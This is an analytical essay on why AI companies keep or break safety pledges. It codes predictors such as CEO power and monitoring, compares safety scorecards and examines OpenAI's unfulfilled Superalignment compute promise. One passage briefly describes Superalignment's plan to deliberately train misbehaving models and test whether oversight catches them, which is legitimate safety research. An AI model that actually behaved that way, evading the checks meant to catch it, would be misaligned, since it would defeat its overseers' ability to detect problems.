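Broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, but studying only the broken ones can badly mislead researchers about why promises are broken. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates this problem with research on economic growth. Many scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed labor, and concluded that repression helped growth. Differences in repression did account for 56 percent of the variation in growth among the East Asian countries. Across the developing world as a whole, where slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones, the figure was 7 percent and the relation was slightly negative.

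Researchers who look only at successes collect "only half the information needed", she wrote, and the same is true of researchers who look only at failures. Of the five companies usually cited as frontier developers, all but Google have a founder as chief executive. Most broken promises will therefore come from founder-run companies, whatever the cause. A safety pledge that a powerful chief executive kept at some sacrifice is as informative as one that a powerful chief executive broke.

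The most useful comparison may be between two promises made by the same company in the same year, one kept and one broken. The chief executive, board and finances are the same for both, so CEO power alone cannot explain the difference. If outsiders could check only the promise that the company kept, that is some evidence that monitoring makes companies more likely to keep their promises.

Geddes also found that researchers can introduce the same bias without choosing cases by their outcome. Specialists on East Asia picked their countries by region, but growth there was unusually high. The equivalent here would be to choose the developers with the most documents, because broken promises lead to lawsuits and official inquiries, which produce documents. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that the problem matters even to researchers who aren't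 trying to generalize. With so few developers, the best remedy is to include every clear promise of a given type, whether or not it made the news.

### Coding rules for the four predictors

Labor repression has no standard measure, so Geddes wrote criteria for scoring countries from 1 to 4. A country scored 1 if, among other things, unions chose their own leaders and strikes were legal and reasonably common. It scored 4 if, for example, unions were illegal or the government controlled them completely. She accepted that experts might disagree about neighboring scores. Written criteria are still valuable in company cases, because they make it harder to rate a chief executive as powerful just because the company is known to have broken its promise.

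The rules below do the same for AI developers. Anything between high and low counts as intermediate. The prediction is that CEO power reduces delivery and that the other three predictors increase it.

| Predictor | High | Low | Finding that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO power over the board | At least two of these hold: the chief executive, alone or with co-founders, controls the shareholder vote; the chief executive chose most of the directors; the chief executive has won an open dispute with the board | None of the three holds | Powerful chief executives keep costly promises as often as weak ones do |
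| Monitoring intensity | Outsiders whom the developer does not control can see the records needed to score the promise, and they look at them | The only evidence is the developer's own statements | Developers break closely checked promises as often as unchecked ones |
| Prior scrutiny | Before the decision, a court, an official body or sustained press coverage had examined the developer's conduct on the same subject | Nobody had done so | Developers with similar records break promises as often after scrutiny as without it |
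| Resource slack | The developer has enough of the promised resource for current operations and the promise together | The developer is already rationing the resource among its teams | Developers with plenty fail to deliver while stretched ones deliver |

The power index from the buyback study would not work here. A founder has usually served longer than most of the directors, and most directors joined after the founder, so two of the index's four measures would be high at nearly every founder-led developer. Voting rights and the right to choose directors vary more across these developers.

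Anthropic shows why an intermediate category is necessary. When it listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven co-founders together held 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, so the chief executive does not choose most of the board.

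Monitoring has to be coded separately for each promise, because outsiders who test a company's models may not know how it divides its computing power. This rule follows a distinction in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical paper on corporate responsibility in AI. The paper's scale runs from outsiders only being able to query a model on the company's terms to their having independent access to internal material such as training data and evaluation logs. In its model, more independent access can move companies from apparent compliance to real accountability, but only under certain conditions.

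Selection bias can distort tests of this prediction. A promise that nobody can check is hard to score, and it usually enters the record only when someone leaks that the company broke it. This would make such promises look worse than they are and monitoring look more effective than it is.

Scrutiny has to come before the decision, because coverage that began when a company broke a promise cannot explain why it broke it.

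In the buyback results, companies with more cash delivered less, which is the opposite of the prediction for resource slack. Whether a company has slack may also depend on the period considered. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. That was almost twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay within 12 months under its purchase and lease commitments, but only about 15 percent of the $895.4 billion it had committed in total. A rich company can also be short of computing power, which is why the rule refers to the resource that the company promised.

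### Where a safety pledge differs from a buyback

Most safety pledges, unlike buyback plans, state no quantity. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, but the company itself decides when it is confident enough (full statement: *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Hindustan Times). The White House commitments are loose in another way, because their end date was unknown when the companies made them. Wang and colleagues note that the companies said they "intend" to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues come into force.

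The records on AI developers are also worse than those Westphal and Zajac used. They took data on share purchases from a commercial database, which they could check against newspapers and news agencies, and details of boards and incentive plans largely from documents that companies had to publish. Only a developer's internal records show how it divides processors among its teams. Outsiders learn about this through leaks, lawsuits or the company's own announcements, and the people behind each of these have reasons to present a partial picture.

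The most serious problem with the analogy may be that buybacks and safety pledges have different audiences. A strong board has a reason to insist that the company carry out a buyback, because directors are supposed to represent the shareholders, who get the money. Safety pledges are for governments, employees and the public, and shareholders may gain if the company quietly drops one. A board that answers to investors could then use its power over the chief executive to break the pledge, and a chief executive who believed in the pledge might need power over the board to keep it. Westphal and Zajac thought that companies would have much less reason to decouple where powerful insiders wanted what outsiders were demanding. A case study therefore has to establish who inside the company wanted to keep a safety pledge before using CEO power to predict what happens to it.

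Employees are an unusual audience because they can see some of what happens inside the company, whereas a shareholder in 1988 had no comparable view of whether a company was buying back its own shares. Employees can also resign or talk to reporters.

Westphal and Zajac studied large companies with published accounts, whereas several AI developers have been privately held. This difference is shrinking, since SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Listing makes CEO power and resource slack easier to code. Anthropic's filing, for example, discloses its cash and commitments. Listing reveals much less about whether a safety team received what the company promised. It also gives new shareholders little control, because Anthropic's public investors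 cannot outvote either the founders or the trust.

Finally, AI developers watch one another closely, and some own parts of others. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Developers also sign the same commitments, sometimes on the same day. In the buyback study, decoupling spread between companies with shared directors, and it could spread more easily in such a small industry. If one developer drops a promise and four rivals then drop theirs to keep up, a simple count would show five failures, although four had the same cause. The first developer to drop its promise is the most informative case, because it could not have been copying the others.

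## Scorecards and interviews across AI companies

Several groups have scored many AI companies on their safety pledges. Wang and colleagues' scores are the most useful for testing the predictors because they cover all 16 signatories of the White House commitments, including those whose conduct never made the news. But the scores have a serious weakness because they depend on what each company published about itself, and a company can decouple and still publish a good deal.

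### Scores for the White House commitments

Each of the study's 30 indicators was worth one point. A company earned the point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements by discussion. Scoring by coin toss would have produced about 50 percent agreement, so the scores involved a fair amount of judgment.

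OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points, or 83.3 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept its other promises without writing about them would have scored badly, so the average can't be read as the share of promises that companies kept.

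Companies averaged 17 percent on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those 11 may have good security but prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. The commitment made little sense for others because they hardly train models. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks by default for this reason in their company table, but the 17 percent average counts Palantir as a zero. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23 percent and 10 companies score zero.

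Public reporting is the exception, because a company that published nothing had broken its promise. The average of 64 percent is therefore close to a real implementation rate. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations for severe risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, whereas publishing a safety evaluation may put customers off. As in the buyback results, companies delivered less where delivering could go against their interests. Part of the difference is reasonable, since a company like Adobe, which was scored on an image generator, has less reason to test for help with weapons.

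### Early signatories and rich companies

In the research on incentive plans, early adopters were more likely than late ones to be serious about the plans. The nearest equivalent here is the date a company signed. Apple is best left out of this comparison because it signed only five months before the evidence cutoff.

Resource slack is harder to test because no measure of spare resources covers all 16 companies. Stock market value is a crude substitute. At the end of 2024, Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were each worth more than $1 trillion, far more than any other signatory.

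The table gives average scores for both comparisons, calculated from the study's company table. The third column leaves out the indicators on weight security and watermarking (marking AI-generated sound and images so people can recognize them). Many signatories had little or nothing to do under those two commitments.

| Group | All 30 indicators | Without watermarking and weight security | Public reporting only |
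|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 (7 companies) | 69% | 68% | 76% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8) | 45% | 40% | 61% |
| Worth over $1 trillion (6) | 58% | 58% | 69% |
| All other signatories (10) | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (2) | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (4) | 71% | 71% | 79% |

Among the 15 companies that signed in 2023, those that signed in July scored much higher than those that signed later. The correlation between signing in July and score is about 0.75, which is too strong to attribute to chance even in such a small group.

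Some commitments did not apply to every company, which made the gap look smaller than it was. Eight of the 16 signatories had no models that produced sound or images, so they automatically received all four watermarking points. Six of those eight had signed in September. Without the watermarking and weight security indicators, the gap grows from 24 to 28 percentage points.

Business model is a bigger problem for this test. Most of the July signatories trained large general-purpose models, while the September group included business software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe. Inflection helps to separate the two explanations because it signed in July but scored only 37 percent, below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74 percent, and they are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. One company is not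 enough to settle the matter, but Inflection's score is some reason to think that the kind of company mattered more than the signing date.

Forum membership also raised scores directly. Companies could satisfy two of the information-sharing indicators through membership, which is worth almost 7 percentage points. On public reporting, where membership did not help, the gap between early and late signatories was only 15 points.

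Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. The incentive-plan research pointed instead to early adopters' motives. The scores are compatible with either explanation.

The six richest signatories did somewhat better than the other ten, but the gap depends on which companies are in each group. The ten include small companies like Cohere and Stability AI, which have fewer people to write documentation and run programs. Apple lowers the richest group's average, which would be 67 percent without it.

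Comparing only the six Forum members is fairer, since all of them train large models. OpenAI and Anthropic, by far the least wealthy of the six, scored 11 points higher than the other four. Both earned full marks on red-teaming, and no trillion-dollar company did. The larger companies did better on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which covers work such as training programs for students and workers. Google, Meta and Microsoft each earned two of its three points, and Anthropic earned none. A large company can easily afford such programs and may have run them without the commitment.

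This looks a little like the buyback study, in which companies with more cash delivered less. However, AI models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic and a small part of what Amazon sells, so there are reasons other than money for the difference. The choice of model also affected the scores. Wang and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model. For Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model of its own, although many of Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models. With six companies and this many differences between them, the scores show at most that wealth did not obviously help.

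### Safety frameworks on paper

The Seoul commitments included a promise to publish a safety framework, which is easy to check. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), 12 companies had published one and six others had promised to but had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The implementation rate among these 18 companies was therefore two-thirds. None of the six is among the richest or most closely watched developers, which loosely fits the predictions for slack and scrutiny.

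Most of the study concerns what the 12 published frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are too large, what safeguards it will use, and who is responsible. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

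Every framework scored poorly by this standard. Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculated that a company could reach 54 percent just by adopting the best practices already in use among the 12 frameworks.

The scores for governance, which cover matters like audits, board oversight and protection for staff who raise concerns, varied more:

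- Anthropic: 49 percent
- OpenAI: 35 percent
- Microsoft: 25 percent
- Amazon: 21 percent
- xAI: 16 percent
- Meta: 15 percent
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: 12 percent

Using these scores as evidence about CEO power over the board would be circular, because they partly measure that power. A company earns governance points for giving its board formal powers over safety decisions. The scores are more useful as evidence about monitoring. Seven of the 12 companies promised nothing about internal audits. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

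These scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which then came third overall and second on governance. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, but a company that has had help from its graders is likely to know what they are looking for.

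Stelling and colleagues also compared versions of the frameworks and concluded that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. Companies often did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. In one case, xAI published a final framework in August 2025 that left out specific capability thresholds from its draft. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

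If someone grades a company's safety framework before and after a revision, a lower score shows that the company openly weakened it. The scores don't show whether a company is ignoring a strong framework that it has left in place.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition, from July 2026, an independent panel of experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators on subjects from current harms to plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud, each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

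OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These shifts may reflect changes in the companies' conduct or in the reviewers' grading.

The grades for individual subjects are more informative than the overall grades. Eight of the nine companies scored higher on information sharing than overall, and Meta scored the same on both. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which covers the most extreme risks. No company scored above a D+ in that subject. Grades for information sharing are presumably higher because publishing information about a safety problem is easier than solving it.

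The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These four companies received the highest grades. A company that never made such a commitment has nothing to withdraw, so counting weakened promises would make the companies that promised least look the most reliable.

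The three scorecards agree on the two leading companies but not on much else:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework, overall | Safety framework, governance | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 25% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% | D+ |
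| Amazon | 67% | 18% | 21% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 16% | F |

The score levels are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues mostly asked whether a company had done something at all, while Stelling and colleagues asked how close its plans came to the standards of much older industries. The differences in rank are still informative. Google did well on the White House commitments but poorly on governance, in part because its framework relied heavily on discretionary wording. The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three groups read many of the same company documents and their scores are far from independent.

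### What disclosure scores miss

A score based on published documents can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a company has kept a share k of its promises. It publishes convincing evidence for a share a of those. It also publishes documents that earn credit for a share b of the promises it has broken, perhaps by describing a program that exists mainly on paper. Its score will then be:

disclosure score = k × a + (1 − k) × b

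A company that kept 90 percent of its promises, documented only half of the ones it kept, and earned no undeserved credit would score 45 percent. A company that kept 40 percent, documented all of them, and earned credit for half of the promises it broke would score 70 percent (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5), even though it decoupled far more.

Scores under the White House rubric can understate or overstate how well a company keeps its commitments. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because its documents did not show that the exercises covered the right risks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps "even if companies simultaneously demonstrated contradictory behavior". Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

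OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research because it had written a Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. It would have earned that point no matter how little computing power its safety researchers received. This is the central problem for a study of decoupling, because a company that decouples would also be expected to have a written policy.

The framework scores have the same gap, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Because they graded the framework's text at face value, breaking this commitment did not lower xAI's score.

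Disclosure scores can also distort a test of the predictors. A company that reporters and officials often ask about safety has a reason to publish more, so prior scrutiny could seem to make companies better at keeping their pledges when it only increased disclosure. Wealth could have a similar effect, because a rich company can pay people to write documents. The wealth bias should have favored Google and Microsoft over OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not explain why the smaller companies scored higher. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have faced more questions about AI safety than anyone else, which would have favored them.

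Penalties might narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. If the state enforces this, ignoring a strong promise will cost a company money. The law could also lead companies to promise less, much as companies announced fewer buybacks once investors could see whether they carried them out.

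### Interviews with ethics staff

In 2023, shortly before the White House commitments, Ali and colleagues published a study based on 25 interviews with employees whose job was to get product teams to follow their companies' stated principles on AI ethics. Most of the obstacles they described were ordinary features of working at a technology company.

Product teams worked toward launch dates, and a concern that might delay a launch was hard to get onto the agenda. The companies also rewarded people for meeting numerical targets, but ethical problems are hard to quantify. Ethics staff relied on knowing the right people and how a product worked, and frequent reorganizations meant they had to keep starting again.

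Raising a concern often depended on one person's willingness to take a risk. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds. A company's practice could drift from what it had announced even if its principles were sincere and its staff were committed.

This account illustrates how decoupling can emerge without anyone intending it. Deadlines and targets had much the same effect as an order to ignore the principles. The account also suggests why a promise with a number in it may be easier to keep. A safety team promised a fixed share of computing power can at least point to a shortfall, without having to argue about what a vaguer promise of "support" means.

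The interviews provide less evidence about CEO power. Top management sets launch dates and targets, so a chief executive who wanted the principles followed could presumably have removed some of the obstacles. If so, the leader's wishes again matter as much as the leader's power over the board.

Interviews also have weaknesses. Ethics staff are likely to notice the arguments they lost, and a product manager might describe the same events differently. The experience of ethics staff may not apply to safety researchers at a company like Anthropic, who work on the models themselves and have more standing. And 25 interviews cannot show how often companies kept their promises.

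Still, they address a question that the White House scores did not resolve. One indicator in those scores was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Anthropic and OpenAI did not, because the researchers found no adequate evidence in the companies' documents. People on those teams would know whether they had the authority to delay a product, but the documents rarely show this.

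More recent surveys have not filled this gap. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the first time for the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. Their answers included information that had not been public. But this is still self-disclosure, and the companies have the same incentive to describe the program and leave out how little of it is running.

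Some developers have since made written promises about the personal risk that Ali and colleagues described. In the framework study, Anthropic scored 90 percent for its provisions on speaking up. Under these provisions, employees can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and the company commits to protecting them from retaliation. Interviews with Anthropic's employees could show whether they use this channel and what happens to those who do.

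## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of its computing power to the team's work. Ten months later, it disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work told a reporter that it had never received close to that amount, while OpenAI told senators that it was keeping its promise. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI never made clear which computing power the fifth referred to, who would receive it, or by when.

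### The announcement

The team studied superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Developers train current models partly by having people judge the answers, which stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an automated researcher, about as capable as a human one, to work on this problem. The team would also use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and would deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years.

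Almost every part of this plan involved training or running large models, so the team needed a lot of computing power, or "compute". The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

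OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. It said at the top of the announcement that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its main research bet but said it expected many teams to contribute. The first wording suggests that the new team would get the compute, while the second leaves open that several teams might share it.

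Media reports also differed on the total. The Decoder described the promise as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day, while the South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of what OpenAI had "secured over the next four years".

### Refused requests and resignations

The main account of what followed is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on a half-dozen unnamed sources. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets. The sources said the Superalignment team's budget was far below the promised fifth and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

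In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this, and one said it had had trouble from the start. If that source is right, the board crisis may have worsened the shortage but cannot have caused it.

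Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded them into its wider research arm. Safety researchers may have more influence if they work next to the people who build the models, but Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

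*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August. Even if OpenAI had then provided the promised computing power, it would have had far fewer specialists to use it.

### How much the team received

Kahn's sources are good evidence that the team received far less than the promised fifth. They all agreed on this, apparently knew the team's work well, and spoke despite fearing for their jobs or their shares in the company. But they spoke within days of the team's breakup, when many of those involved were presumably angry, and they may have discussed their accounts beforehand. A researcher would also know more about the computing power the team received than about the company's total, though this matters less when the shortfall is so large. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request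 for comment.

Leike's public statement is stronger evidence for a narrower point, that the team was sometimes short of compute. After he resigned, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that this had made the research harder and harder over the past few months. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) took its headline from his statement that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike had co-led the team, and he used his own name when OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that the company had never done this. But Leike gave no figure in these posts, and the team could have been short of compute even if it received everything it was promised.

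The only figure comes from a 2026 New Yorker investigation. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. This agrees with Kahn's account, though the two may share sources. The old hardware makes the shortfall worse. If the team's processors did half as much work as the company's average processor, 2 percent of the processors would provide 1 percent of the computing power.

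Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether the team got its processors, and the testimony added little. Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. Courthouse News reported that former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about safety processes. However, the judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal.

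Sutskever's testimony is a reason not to count his departure as evidence. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

### What 20 percent could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year over the same period, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth.

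The confusion is possible because "compute" can mean either the processors or the work they do. If a company dedicates a fifth of its processors to a team for four years, the team gets a fifth of the company's computing output every year. If it instead dedicates a fixed amount of work, equal to a fifth of one year's output, it can spread that work over four years and give the team a quarter of it each year.

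This example uses invented numbers, with OpenAI's fleet of processors at 100 units in July 2023 and 200 units a year later. A fifth of the original fleet is 20 units, or 5 units a year if spread over four years. A fifth of the current fleet is 40 units. If the team received 1 to 2 percent of the current fleet, it had 2 to 4 units, which is too little on all three readings. The last column gives the figures for a fleet that had quadrupled instead, where the same percentages come to 4 to 8 units.

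| Reading of the promise | Promised in a year | Delivered, if the fleet doubled | Delivered, if the fleet quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 fleet, for all four years | 20 units | 10–20% | 20–40% |
| The same amount, spread over four years | 5 units | 40–80% | 80% to more than all of it |
| A fifth of the current fleet | 40 units, or 80 if the fleet quadrupled | 5–10% | 5–10% |

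On the weakest of these readings, OpenAI might have kept its promise. With a 2 percent share, the team would have reached 5 units once the fleet was two and a half times its original size. With a 1 percent share, the fleet would have had to be five times its original size. The team existed for only ten months, so the fleet would have had to grow quickly. For the team to reach 20 units with either share, the fleet would have had to grow to at least ten times its original size.

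The third reading has the least support in the announcement, because "secured to date" seems to exclude anything OpenAI bought later. The first reading seems to me the most natural in ordinary English, so I use it for the main score. On these numbers, OpenAI delivered between 10 and 20 percent of what it promised, which is a decoupling score of 0.8 to 0.9.

Kahn's sources alone don't establish whether OpenAI met its promise on the weaker reading. They said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but that would also be true if the team had received 5 units out of 100. The team received less than 5 units only if the New Yorker's figure is right and the fleet's growth was modest.

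OpenAI may also have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, although it would then have had little reason to break up the team in the first. Out of a total of 20 units, for example, the team might have been due 2 units a year for three years and the other 14 in the last. On that schedule, a share of 1 to 2 percent would have been adequate in the first year, and nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise before July 2027. Buyback plans without a deadline have the same defect.

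### OpenAI's reply to the senators

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July, citing Kahn's article among others. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had supplied.

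The 2023 announcement supports Kwon on one point, since OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. It does not support him on the purpose of the compute, which OpenAI had promised for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as additional, whereas Kwon's term "AI safety" could include both. Kwon also referred to "a multi-year period", while the announcement had specified "four years".

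These changes greatly affect the score. Suppose that in one year OpenAI used 3 units of computing power on superintelligence alignment, 7 on testing new models for dangerous abilities and 10 on training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. It could count all 20 units toward the pledge under Kwon's description, but only 3 under the original wording, or perhaps a few more if some of the testing also helped with future systems.

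OpenAI kept the one-fifth figure but widened what counted toward it, and Kwon presented the broader promise as the one the company had made all along. An open revision would have given critics a date on which the old promise ended. Outsiders had no records to check either version against.

### Later safety teams

OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. Business Today (2026) called this the second time the company had broken up a core safety unit. The comparison with Superalignment is weak, however, because Mission Alignment's work needed little computing power. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's stated mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity.

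The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". A spokesperson said the team's other members would do similar work in their new roles (Çıtak, 2026). OpenAI had given a similar explanation in 2024, when it moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. In both cases the work may have continued, but it became harder for outsiders to follow because there was no longer a team whose budget they could ask about.

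OpenAI is not known to have promised any later safety team a specific amount or share of compute. Altman told the New Yorker, as quoted by Tech Brew, that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a promise so broad that the company could hardly break it.

### Scarcity or discretion

One explanation for the shortfall is that OpenAI had no compute to spare. ChatGPT was only seven months old when OpenAI made the promise, and demand for it was hard to forecast. Customers expect immediate answers, so research experiments are easier to delay. Turning customers away would have lost OpenAI revenue that could pay for more processors, including processors for safety research. Training a new model also ties up many processors for a long time. Altman and Sutskever may have meant what they promised in July and found by the winter that every team was short of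 compute. On this account, the team's troubles grew after November because demand grew, and Sutskever's absence was a coincidence.

The other explanation is that OpenAI's leaders wanted to stay free to decide where the compute went. They had promised compute that the company had already secured, so they were not waiting for a supplier. They then budgeted the team's compute quarterly, as they did for everyone else, which let them regularly reconsider its share. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever, of the people on the team, had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. If so, the team's share depended on who asked for it as well as on how many processors the company had.

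The leaders may also have lost faith in the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. They could have had good reasons, since committing a fifth of a company's processors to one research plan for four years is a large risk. But in that case, they could have said so and withdrawn the promise.

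A third possibility is that a team of 25 could not yet use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. This might explain why the team never had the full amount, but not why managers refused the requests it did make.

If OpenAI had the processors and gave them to product teams, this would not be a capacity failure, even if processors were scarce and the other uses were pressing. Scarcity would explain the leaders' choice, and it would support the prediction that companies with little slack deliver less.

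The case supports that prediction only through nearly circular reasoning. OpenAI's refusal of requests for processors is evidence both that it was rationing them, which counts as low slack under the coding rules, and that it did not deliver. Coding slack properly would require knowing whether other teams were also short of processors at the time.

Scarcity could plausibly explain why the team did not get 20 units, but it does not explain well why the team did not get even 5. When the fleet was 100 units, giving the team 20 would have left 80 for everyone else, which is a real sacrifice. With a fleet of 200, the same 20 units would have left 180, and 5 units would have been only one-fortieth of the total.

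The buyback research suggests that scarcity was not the cause, since companies with more cash flow delivered less, perhaps because managers wanted to keep control of the cash. Compute differs from cash in that a shortage makes each processor more valuable, which gives managers more reason to keep control of it. Scarcity and managers' desire for discretion could therefore both have contributed at OpenAI. The public evidence cannot separate their effects, though the company's internal records could.

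| Internal record | What it would show if compute was short everywhere | What it would show if leaders were protecting their discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Log of flex requests | Managers refused most teams about equally often | Other teams got extra compute in weeks when Superalignment did not |
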